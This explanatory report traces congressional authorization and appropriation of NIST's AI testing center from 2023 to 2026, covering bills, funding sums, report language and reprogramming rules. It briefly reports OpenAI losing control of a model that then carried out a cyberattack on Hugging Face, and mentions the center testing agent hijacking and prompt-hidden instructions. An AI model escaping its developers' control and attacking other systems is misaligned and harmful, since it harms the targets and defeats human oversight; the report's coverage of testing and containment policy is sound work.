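# Congressional appropriations for NIST's AI safety and evaluation work, 2023 to 2026

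## How Congress creates a federal office and how it pays for one

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the United States government's measurement agency. Its laboratories develop measurement methods and technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. Since late 2023, NIST has housed a small office ("the center") that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and security flaws. The center has had three names in three years, and Congress has never passed a law establishing it. Congress funds it each year as part of a much larger appropriation for NIST's research.

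Congress creates a federal office through one law and funds it through another. Different committees write these laws, and Congress can pass either without the other. So far, it has funded the center but has not passed a law creating it.

### The center and its three names

The center began with an executive order on AI, a directive that a president issues without a vote of Congress. President Joe Biden signed it at the end of October 2023. Two days later the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish a US AI Safety Institute, led by NIST, to help with the department's duties under the order. The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them, and provide environments where outside researchers could study their risks.

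In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and would stay within NIST. The department described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Its staff would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign ones. Because the agreements are voluntary, the center needs a developer's consent to test a model before its release.

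On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The office got its third name that autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 list twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner, where the current one has only "NIST staff".

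None of these changes needed Congress, and neither does changing who runs the center. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, the administration planned in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. By November it had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

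### The center and NIST's other AI work

People often confuse CAISI's budget with those of NIST's other AI programs. In slides dated 27 March, NIST (2026) presented CAISI's work alongside that of the Information Technology Laboratory, one of the agency's long-standing research laboratories.

CAISI tested frontier models, the most capable ones. Its staff measured general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, assessed models' possible uses in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and examined new Chinese models soon after release. They also built a simulated office suite with thousands of realistic files to test how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent working inside it. Agreements with leading developers gave them privileged access to models before and after release. CAISI also chaired a task force on AI and national security, whose members included the departments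 of Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency.

The laboratory works on measurement more generally. Its GenAI program supports evaluations of generated text, images, video and code, including deepfakes. Another program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, helps organizations evaluate the systems they use. Researchers elsewhere in NIST also study AI. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists CAISI as one activity in a portfolio spread across the agency's laboratories.

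A figure for "NIST AI" is therefore a poor guide to the center's funding. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress counted $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the center.

### Authorization and appropriation

An *authorization* is a law that can create or continue a government agency or program, assign it duties and place limits on it. It may also state how much money Congress can later provide, but it does not provide that money. An *appropriation* is a law that lets an agency make financial commitments and pay them from the Treasury. This permission, called budget authority, is for stated purposes and usually lasts for a stated period. These definitions come from *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress.

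The Constitution bars money from leaving the Treasury without an appropriation. The requirement that Congress authorize a program first comes instead from the chambers' own rules, which the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850. The House wanted to separate policy debates from its appropriations bills because the debates were delaying the bills.

Legislative committees write authorizations, and the Appropriations Committee in each chamber writes the spending bills through subcommittees that each cover a group of agencies. NIST's legislative committees are the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A member of one of these committees can therefore win a new program for NIST but have no say over the first draft of its budget.

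Authorizing laws often contain the phrase "authorized to be appropriated", followed by an amount. Congress began using the phrase in the 1920s. The amount is at least a recommendation from the legislative committee to the appropriators, and under the chambers' rules it is also a ceiling, because anything above it counts as unauthorized. Congress may appropriate less, and Saturno cites a House precedent that even the words "not less than" before a sum do not oblige Congress to appropriate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* distinguishes an authorized amount, which may expire after a few years, from the program's legal authority, which may continue.

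### One budget year

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year it ends in. FY2027 began on 1 October 2026.

Work on a budget starts more than a year before the money becomes available. NIST sends a request to the Department of Commerce, which adjusts it to fit the administration's priorities and forwards it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB replies with the amounts it will accept. The president then sends Congress a request for the whole government. This request is due by law in early February but often arrives later. Congress can ignore any figure in it.

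Congress funds NIST through the annual Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, which also funds the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each prepare a version, then amend and approve it at a meeting called a markup. Each committee also issues a report that explains its bill and gives agencies instructions for using the money. These instructions generally lack the force of law. Negotiators from both chambers then agree on one bill and usually attach an explanatory statement, which explains the final version and gives agencies similar instructions. The president then signs or vetoes the bill.

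The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) tracks this sequence in a table with columns for the previous year's enacted amounts, the president's request, the Senate bill, the House bill and the final act. At the end of April 2026, only the first two columns had figures. President Trump signed the FY2026 act, which combined the CJS bill with two others, on 23 January 2026, almost four months after the fiscal year began.

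After an appropriations act is signed, an agency divides its appropriation among its programs in a spend plan. For an office without its own line in the act, this plan matters nearly as much as the act itself. The FY2026 act called for a spend plan from NIST's director, according to Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*. A timeline in the 2025 edition of NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* shows that the plan goes to the Department of Commerce and OMB, then to Congress, and that the funds reach NIST only after Congress approves it.

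Several budgets are in progress at once. The June 2026 edition of NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows the review of the FY2026 spend plan, the House and Senate markups for FY2027 and the administration's first work on FY2028 on one timeline. If an official asks for more staff in the spring, the money may arrive two years later.

### Continuing resolutions and earmarks

Congress rarely finishes its regular appropriations bills by 1 October. To keep agencies open, it passes a continuing resolution (CR), which usually funds them at the previous year's rate. This constrains offices that are trying to grow the most. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* describes CRs as normally interim measures that sometimes cover a full year. Congress passed a full-year CR for FY2025, and NIST's research budget did not change.

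Earmarks also make NIST's budget totals harder to interpret. An earmark is money that Congress sets aside for a named outside project, often at a university in a member's state. Recent projects in NIST's budget include the University of Kansas Cancer Center and a design hub at the Maryland Institute College of Art. This money counts toward NIST's total, but the agency's scientists cannot spend it on their own work. The March edition of NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists earmarks separately from research, and they came to about a third of the agency's main research account for FY2026. The American Institute of Physics leaves them out of most of the figures in its budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), for the same reason. Totals that include earmarks can show growth in a year when NIST's research budget was flat or fell.

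### Where the center's money is

The CJS act funds NIST through three main accounts. Industrial Technology Services supports programs for manufacturers. Construction of Research Facilities pays for buildings and maintenance. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories and many programs, including the center.

Congress appropriates STRS as a lump sum, and the law has no separate line for the center. NIST breaks the account down in the justification it sends to Congress with each request, but it chooses those headings and can change them. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists "Laboratory Programs" as the first program under STRS. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* instead lists "Critical and Emerging Technology Measurement and Standards" first. Anyone looking for the center's budget has to consult committee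 reports, explanatory statements and spend plans.

Lump sums of this kind reflect a long-standing division between authorizing laws and appropriations. In the nineteenth century, Saturno writes, authorizing laws were broad and permanent, and Congress controlled the details through its annual spending acts. As the government grew, authorizing laws became more specific and appropriations more general, on the assumption that the statutes would guide agencies in using the money. The center fits this pattern badly because no statute describes it and it has no appropriations line of its own.

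### Funded without a statute, authorized without funds

The House rule forbids an appropriation in a general spending bill for any purpose that Congress has not already authorized. If a statute lets an agency do a kind of work, the House treats money for that work as authorized, even if the statute does not name the office that does it. Money for the center to test AI models can therefore qualify under NIST's long-standing statutory authority for research on measurement and standards, and under the specific AI duties Congress gave NIST in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

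Biden's order alone could not authorize the institute, because House precedents do not accept an executive order as an authorization unless someone can show that it derives from a statute. In January 2025 Trump revoked the order, which had prompted the institute's creation, but NIST kept its statutory powers and its appropriation. The institute carried on until Lutnick renamed it.

A program can receive money without an authorization. The House rule against unauthorized appropriations applies only when a member objects on the floor by raising a point of order. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the provision comes out of the bill. But the House can waive such objections in advance, and the rule does not cover continuing resolutions. The Senate's rule is even narrower and mainly restrains amendments by individual senators. Once an appropriation becomes law, the lack of a separate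 authorization largely stops mattering, because the appropriation "carries its own authorization", according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. That authorization covers only the money in question, and under House rules, having funded an unauthorized activity before does not authorize funding it again.

Congress may also authorize a program and then appropriate less than the stated amount, or nothing. The agency may make up the difference from another appropriation only where a law allows the transfer. It has more freedom within a lump-sum account such as STRS. If Congress wrote the center into law without adding money to STRS, NIST could still pay for the center from that account, within any limits Congress had set, but would have less for other research there. The new statutory duties would bind NIST even if it lacked the money to carry them out, because a funding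 shortage does not repeal them.

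## The bills that would write the center into law, and the sums they authorize

Congress authorized money for NIST's AI work before the center existed. A 2020 law set yearly amounts for AI at NIST and a 2022 law set them for the whole agency, but Congress then appropriated less than either law authorized. Since 2024, members of both chambers have proposed bills to establish the center. One of these bills authorized no money for it, while a 2026 draft would authorize $100 million a year, ten times what the center now receives.

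### The authorizations of 2020 and 2022

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gave NIST most of its AI duties, which include researching how to measure AI systems, supporting voluntary technical standards, and developing a framework that organizations can use to manage AI risks. The act authorized $64 million for this work in FY2021, $70.4 million in FY2022, $77.4 million in FY2023, $85.2 million in FY2024 and $93.7 million in FY2025, or about $391 million in total. It set no amounts for later years, although NIST's duties continued.

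In 2026, members of Congress counted $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. That is less than the act authorized for its first year and about 59 percent of what it authorized for its last year.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated about $50 billion to the Department of Commerce for semiconductor manufacturing and research, which the department could spend without another vote. The act also authorized funding for the science agencies without appropriating it. The amounts authorized for NIST's laboratories were about $979 million in FY2023, $1.05 billion in FY2024 and $1.12 billion in FY2025, rising to about $1.28 billion in FY2027.

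Congress appropriated $1.08 billion for STRS in FY2024, which meets the authorized figure only if about $223 million in earmarks is counted. Without the earmarks, NIST had roughly $857 million for its own work, almost a fifth less than the act authorized. The gap widened in FY2025, when the authorized amount rose again and a full-year continuing resolution kept NIST's research budget flat.

The sums in the newer bills would bind the appropriators no more than these did.

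### Two bills in 2024

In 2024 the House and Senate committees that oversee NIST both approved bills to establish its AI testing office in law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178), in April. It had eight cosponsors from both parties. As introduced, it gave the Department of Commerce a year to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" whose director would report to the head of NIST.

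The institute would help companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI systems. Its staff would research the safety, security and limits of models, build testing environments, and conduct red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. They would also write guidelines on detecting AI-generated content and coordinate with similar institutes abroad. A separate program would let developers volunteer their models for testing. The bill gave NIST no new enforcement power.

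S. 4178 would have expanded NIST's hiring authority, but the section creating the institute did not authorize any appropriation for it. NIST can hire up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal federal rules on hiring and pay, under an authority that expires in 2027. The bill would have raised the limit to 30 and extended the authority to the end of 2035. The director could also have accepted gifts from public and private sources, though not from foreign governments.

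The House bill was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497. The House Science Committee approved it on 11 September 2024, in a session covered by Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*. The bill would have created a center at NIST to research the robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems, and a consortium of outside organizations to support the center. It authorized $10 million and extended the special hiring authority by two years, to 2029.

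The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, covered H.R. 9497 in its *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) for the House Science Committee, and S. 4178 in a table of the same title for the Senate Commerce Committee. It expected neither bill to cause direct spending, which is spending that needs no further vote by Congress. It did not estimate the spending that would depend on later appropriations, or how quickly NIST would use the $10 million in the House bill. The only sum in its summary of S. 4178 was for a different body, a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology. The Department of Commerce could have used between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to set it up.

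A bill marked "not estimated" could still cost money. In the same House table, CBO estimated the cost of a bill that authorized $5 million a year for five years for NIST's work on biosecurity. CBO expected NIST to spend $23 million of the $25 million within the five years and the rest afterward, if Congress appropriated the money. Congress had no such estimate for the two bills on the AI center.

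Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025 because neither had passed both chambers. H.R. 9497 got no further than the committee vote. Cantwell's committee approved S. 4178 on 31 July 2024 but did not formally report it to the full Senate until 18 December. Sponsors have to reintroduce lapsed bills in a new Congress.

Other bills that the Senate committee approved that summer would have added to NIST's AI work. One called for a pilot program with the Department of Energy to test AI systems for vulnerabilities, and another for voluntary guidelines on evaluating AI systems. A third would have made developers of certain systems certify that they met testing standards set by the Department of Commerce. The only other sum in CBO's summaries of the committee's NIST bills on AI was $5 million in S. 3849, the Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act, for grants to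 host standards meetings.

### New proposals in 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced in January 2026 that he would introduce a bill to codify the center. He argued at a House hearing that month that the country needed an office with a long-term mission rather than a new agency under each administration, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported codification and wanted the center to focus on technical standards, which he considered NIST's strength.

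Senators reintroduced their bill in February as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, put a section on the center at the front of a much broader bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516.

Lieu's section closely resembles the House bill of 2024. It provides for a center and a consortium, extends the hiring authority by the same two years, and authorizes $10 million. The center would keep its 2025 name, CAISI, and NIST's director or a designee would lead it. The section would last six years, but the $10 million is for FY2027 only. Lieu made the center's creation "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would have to establish it only if Congress provided money.

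The largest sum is in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June and written by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. This one would authorize $100 million for the center in each of FY2027, FY2028 and FY2029. Any money Congress appropriated under it would stay available until spent.

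The draft that authorizes the $100 million gives the center's director 27 duties, one of which is to have the center license private organizations to audit frontier developers. The center would set the auditors' qualifications, review their findings, suspend or revoke their licenses, and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. Developers would generally have to report serious safety incidents to the center within 15 days of discovering them. The present center relies on voluntary agreements and does none of this work.

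The draft would also let the center raise money outside the annual spending bills by charging fees to the auditors it licenses and to large frontier developers. The latter are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fees could not exceed the center's costs, and the director could spend them "without further appropriation", even in a year when the Appropriations Committees gave the center nothing. This is the only one of these proposals that would supply the center with money directly, though the whole section would expire after three years.

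Other parts of the draft would override many state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. UIDP, a membership organization for universities and companies, expected Congress to split the draft into several bills. The House Science Committee had signaled it was ready to consider the parts on research, standards and innovation. Sixteen days after the draft's date, Obernolte introduced a separate bill on the center.

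### What H.R. 9363 would establish

The House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would write the center into law but includes none of the draft's audits, state-law provisions or fees. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with four cosponsors, including Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat.

The committee worked from the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaces the bill's entire text. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST and three months to appoint its director. The new name replaces "Standards" with "Security" and keeps the initials CAISI, but the new entry for the act's table of contents still has the old name.

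Much of the bill describes work the center already does. Staff would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, look for security flaws and signs of malign foreign activity, and compare U.S. capabilities with those of adversaries. They would help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards and assess whether companies were adopting them. They would also test and improve defenses against attacks such as tampering with a model, extracting it, or hiding instructions in its input.

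Some of the center's duties under H.R. 9363 would be new or broader. The 2025 announcement of CAISI described unclassified evaluations, while the bill provides for voluntary agreements that cover classified ones as well. The director would have a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Within 180 days, the center would have to publish a definition of the AI systems that matter for national or economic security. Many of its other duties depend on that definition.

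The director would have no power to regulate or enforce. Information from developers would be exempt from public-records requests, and the center could publish it only with their consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company that supplied it. The center would not have to publish its own evaluations.

The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to report the center's budget to NIST's legislative committees each year, within 90 days of the president's budget request. The report would also cover the center's goals, performance measures, and any staff shortage. The Secretary could also study whether to move the center elsewhere in the Department of Commerce or make it a separate agency, and could recommend how much funding it should have.

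The bill would authorize $20 million a year for all this work from FY2027 through FY2032, or $120 million in total. But the section would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, about two months into FY2032, the last year for which it authorizes money.

The authorization in H.R. 9363 could also limit the center's funding, since an authorized sum is a ceiling under House and Senate rules. No statute now sets a ceiling for the center, and the bill would set one of $20 million a year. Congress could still appropriate more, but a member who wanted to hold the center's funding down could cite that figure.

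### The committee vote and the two withdrawn increases

The House Science Committee took up H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026 and approved it by 29 votes to none, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. Before the final vote, it added three amendments by voice vote, all sponsored by Democrats. Bill Foster's concerns standards for AI agents, Foushee's adds research on explaining and interpreting how models work, and George Whitesides's directs the center to evaluate trends in autonomous AI research and development. Foushee withdrew another proposal, for assessments of AI's effects on child safety.

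The committee therefore gave the center more to do but left its authorized sum at $20 million. Obernolte's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would have raised that sum to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that he called the lower figure "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that no one could yet know how much the center needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

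Babin also favored a higher figure and promised to work with the sponsors on it. But he wanted to authorize the center in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", evidently worried that a larger sum might lose the bill support later. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, would have voted for Obernolte's amendment, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. She too looked forward to working with Babin on the figure. She had withdrawn her own amendment, which the committee's record summarizes only as authorizing appropriations and the reimbursement of loans.

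The chairman, the senior Democrat and the bill's author all wanted more than $20 million, but the committee approved $20 million. The three disagreed about timing and tactics.

So far, there is little justification for the specific figure of $100 million. Obernolte's own draft from earlier that month had the same figure, but it also had to cover licensing auditors and handling incident reports, neither of which is in H.R. 9363. The center may well need $100 million for testing alone, since models have become more capable and the bill adds classified work, but no one at the markup gave an estimate that separated those costs.

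Obernolte returned to the subject at a House hearing in July, telling Kratsios that the center would probably need "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop reported that he cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that it had lost control of a model, which then carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. Kratsios agreed that the center could use more resources but did not endorse a figure. He emphasized recruitment. Private companies pay people who can test these models far more than the government does, so he wanted the center to attract them for limited tours of duty.

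H.R. 9363 would let the Secretary of Commerce hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap of 15 but withdrew that as well, again because he did not know the right number. His draft with Trahan has no cap for the center and would also repeal the existing limit of 15 on NIST's own special hires.

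Read literally, the cap of 15 might cover every officer and employee the Secretary appoints to the center. It applies to personnel appointed "under this subsection", and the same subsection contains the Secretary's general power to hire for the center. The heading, "Critical Technical Experts", and the debate at the markup both suggest that the drafters meant to limit only the specially paid experts. Congress could settle the question by changing "subsection" to "paragraph".

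H.R. 9363 was one of ten bills the committee approved that day, and six of the others would assign work to NIST. Those six cover guidelines for making federal data usable in AI training, documentation for AI models, tools for identifying AI-generated content, a database of AI flaws, a framework of AI workforce skills, and measurement of data centers' energy and water use. If Congress enacted these bills without raising NIST's appropriation, the center would have to compete with the new programs for money.

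### Where the bills stand

H.R. 9363 had not advanced past the committee as of the latest available record. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the 25 June vote as the most recent action and shows seven cosponsors, five Republicans and two Democrats. The bill will lapse, as the 2024 bills did, if it does not pass both chambers before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

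Congress can pass a short bill with broad support without a separate floor debate by attaching it to a larger bill that it expects to pass. A common choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. The National AI Initiative Act became law this way, as part of the FY2021 defense act. In June, UIDP predicted that a few provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft would end up in the year-end defense bill. The U.S. House has debated this year's version, H.R. 8800, on the floor. Even if the center's statute were included in that bill, the center's money would still have to come through the CJS bill or a fee clause like the one in the draft.

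Other AI legislation was competing for Congress's time. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee markup of that act in September. After the Hugging Face attack, he also sought to add language on containing AI systems. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cited a report by the news site Semafor that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate. Their talks carry some weight because Cruz chairs the Senate committee that would handle a bill on the center and Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority.

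The table sets out the laws and proposals with their sums.

| Law or proposal | Sum authorized | Main duties | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | $64 million in FY2021, rising to $93.7 million in FY2025, for NIST's AI work | Measurement research, voluntary standards, risk-management framework | Enacted; yearly sums ended with FY2025 |
| CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | About $979 million in FY2023, rising to about $1.28 billion in FY2027, for NIST's laboratories | NIST research in general | Enacted; research appropriations fell short |
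| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178, 2024) | None for the institute | AI Safety Institute: research, voluntary testing, guidelines | Reported to the Senate in December 2024; lapsed |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497, 2024) | $10 million | Center and consortium for AI reliability and safety research | Approved in committee in September 2024; lapsed |
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516, 2026) | $10 million for FY2027 | Center and consortium; evaluations and measurement research | Introduced in the House |
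| Great American AI Act (draft, 2026) | $100 million a year for FY2027–2029, plus fees | Evaluations, licensing of auditors, incident reports | Discussion draft |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363, 2026) | $20 million a year for FY2027–2032 | Voluntary evaluations, including classified ones; security research; support for standards | Approved in committee, 29–0, in June 2026 |

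## How instructions in committee reports and riders steer NIST's money

The center's $10 million figure comes from the explanatory statement that negotiators attached to the FY2026 act. The act itself gives NIST a lump sum for research. Instructions in these statements and in committee reports, known as report language, are rarely legally binding. Agencies follow most of them anyway, because the committees that write them also write the next year's budget.

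### What binds an agency in law

Both chambers vote on an appropriations bill and the president signs it, but the reports and statements that accompany it go through neither step. *Regular Appropriations Acts*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Stiff 2021), therefore treats them as evidence of what Congress meant. A court may use them to interpret an ambiguous law, but they cannot add a requirement that the law lacks.

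The Government Accountability Office (GAO) applied this rule in its 1975 LTV Aerospace decision. Congress had given the Navy money to start developing a new fighter. In their report, the negotiators made the money conditional on the Navy adapting whichever fighter the Air Force selected. The Air Force chose the F-16, but the Navy chose a different design, which became the F/A-18. LTV Aerospace, which had hoped to build a carrier version of the F-16, protested. GAO found nothing illegal in the Navy's choice because the condition was in the report, not the act. It warned that agencies ignore such instructions "at the peril of strained relations with the Congress".

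The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had used part of a lump-sum appropriation to run a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress knew about the program from the agency's budget testimony, but no statute mentioned it. In 1985 the agency ended the program's clinical services to put the resources into a nationwide effort, and children who had been eligible for those services sued.

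The Court held unanimously that judges could not review the agency's decision. Justice David Souter wrote that a lump sum is meant to let an agency adapt to changing circumstances and spend the money where it will do the most good. The agency must weigh each program against its other priorities, and if Congress has put no restriction in the statute, a court has no legal standard for judging its choice. The agency must still spend the money on purposes the law permits. Souter added that ignoring Congress's expectations could expose the agency to "grave political consequences".

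The center, which also lacks a statute and a budget line of its own, is in much the same legal position as that program.

Congress can make report language binding by adopting it in the text of the act. In 2008 GAO reviewed seven provisions of an appropriations act that referred to amounts or conditions in the explanatory statement. It concluded that agencies had to follow those amounts and conditions, because Congress had clearly meant to adopt them and anyone could look up the exact terms.

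### What the CJS acts adopt

Recent acts that include the CJS bill have a clause about the explanatory statement, but it probably does not make the statement binding. Under section 4 of Congress's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024), the statement has the same effect on the allocation of funds "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". A conference committee is a formal panel of negotiators from both chambers, and its explanatory statements do not bind agencies either. Stiff concludes that the clause mainly identifies the document courts should consult first when the law is unclear.

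The FY2026 act has the same clause with a new date, and it refers to the chair of the House committee instead of the Senate committee, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The full-year continuing resolution for FY2025 carried forward most of the FY2024 amounts and conditions without a new explanatory statement.

Congress did adopt parts of the statement elsewhere in the FY2024 act. The paragraph on STRS reserves money for earmarks "in the amounts" listed in a table in the statement, and it forbids NIST to transfer that money to any other purpose. The amount of each earmark is therefore binding. The same paragraph, which does not mention AI, caps spending on official receptions at $5,000 and lets NIST provide local transportation for summer research students.

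The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which comes next in the act, has less freedom than NIST because it must follow the act's procedure for moving money between programs if it departs from the statement's amounts for specific activities. *S. 2354* (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee's CJS bill for FY2026, went further and required NOAA to spend about $4.85 billion "in the amounts specified" in the committee's tables. For NIST, that bill and the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House version for FY2027, tie only earmarks to a table and place no similar requirement on research programs.

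### "Up to $10 million" and "no less than $55 million"

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis of the CJS act's technology funding, quotes the two figures for NIST's AI work in the FY2026 statement. Congress set a floor of "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and a ceiling of "up to $10,000,000" for expanding NIST's AI efforts through the center. Members of Congress count the center's money as part of the $55 million.

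If NIST gave the center $4 million, it would comply with the instruction, since "up to" $10 million allows any amount from zero to $10 million. It would then have to spend at least $51 million on other AI research to reach the $55 million floor. If it spent only $45 million there, its total would be $49 million, $6 million short. That would depart from the committees' instruction but would not by itself break the law, because neither figure is legally binding.

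The wording therefore protects funding for AI research at NIST as a whole better than it protects funding for the center. The center's dollar figure is a maximum, so NIST can spend less and still comply.

If Congress put the same phrase in the act, NIST could still lawfully give the center $4 million, but not $11 million. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend more than an appropriation's cap, as Stiff explains in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*. To guarantee the center $10 million, Congress would have to write "not less than $10,000,000" into the act, which would make it illegal to give the center only $4 million.

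NIST could spend the other $6 million elsewhere in its laboratories without violating the Impoundment Control Act, which limits the executive branch's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. The Act could apply if NIST or the White House held back part of STRS, but spending money on a different program in the same account does not count as withholding it.

Moving money between accounts is harder. Under the FY2024 act, the Department of Commerce could transfer up to 5 percent of one appropriation to another if the receiving appropriation grew by no more than 10 percent. Transfers also had to follow the act's reprogramming procedure.

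### Reprogramming and spend plans

Reprogramming means shifting money from one program to another within the same account. Section 505, which Congress repeats in its CJS acts, is legally binding and requires an agency to notify both Appropriations Committees 15 days before it reprograms money in certain ways. These include starting or ending a program, reorganizing or renaming an office, and cutting a program's funds or staff by 10 percent. An agency must also give notice before it adds more than $500,000 or 10 percent to a program, whichever is less.

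Whether NIST must notify the committees about a $4 million allocation may therefore depend on when it chooses that amount. If its spend plan allocates $10 million to the center and NIST later cuts that to $4 million, the 60 percent reduction is well over the threshold. If the plan allocates $4 million from the start, NIST has no cut to report.

The Senate committee's FY2027 *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, written for another spending bill, describes this use of spend plans. Agencies under that bill must submit a plan within 45 days of enactment to "establish the baseline" for reprogramming, the same deadline as in the FY2026 CJS agreement. But NIST could not count on the committees accepting a low baseline, because they see the plan and can compare it with their own figures.

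In the FY2026 agreement, the committees also told agencies not to cut or reprogram any program listed in the report "without prior approval of the Committees", according to Federal Budget IQ. The committees cannot enforce that demand in court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let part of Congress overturn an executive decision without passing a law. GAO therefore considers a committee veto over reprogramming unconstitutional, even if Congress writes it into a statute. Congress may still require an agency to give notice and wait before reprogramming funds.

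GAO also concludes that an agency may legally disregard an informal limit on reprogramming, but thinks agencies are unlikely to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* describes how committees continued to review agencies' plans after *Chadha*, despite the executive branch's constitutional objections.

Agencies have practical reasons to cooperate with appropriators. Appropriators wanted the FY2026 spend plans before their oversight hearings and their first FY2027 decisions. If NIST ignored an instruction in February, its leaders might have to explain why to the same committee that spring, while it was drafting NIST's next budget. Appropriators could respond by cutting the account, moving the instruction into the act, or replacing the lump sum with separate amounts for each program. With separate amounts, NIST would lose the flexibility it now has.

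This pressure works best when the agency wants more money than the president has requested for it, and is weaker if the agency's leaders want the program to shrink.

### Instructions without a dollar figure

Committees also use report language to request studies, name research subjects and tell agencies how to manage their staff. Stiff describes two lawsuits that tested such instructions. In one case, Congress had given the FBI $500,000 in its FY2013 act to review how the bureau had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The explanatory statement contained instructions for the FBI to consider new evidence about the attacks and report its findings to the committees. Plaintiffs sued, arguing that the FBI's report had left out some of that evidence. The court dismissed the case because the act funded the review but did not require a report.

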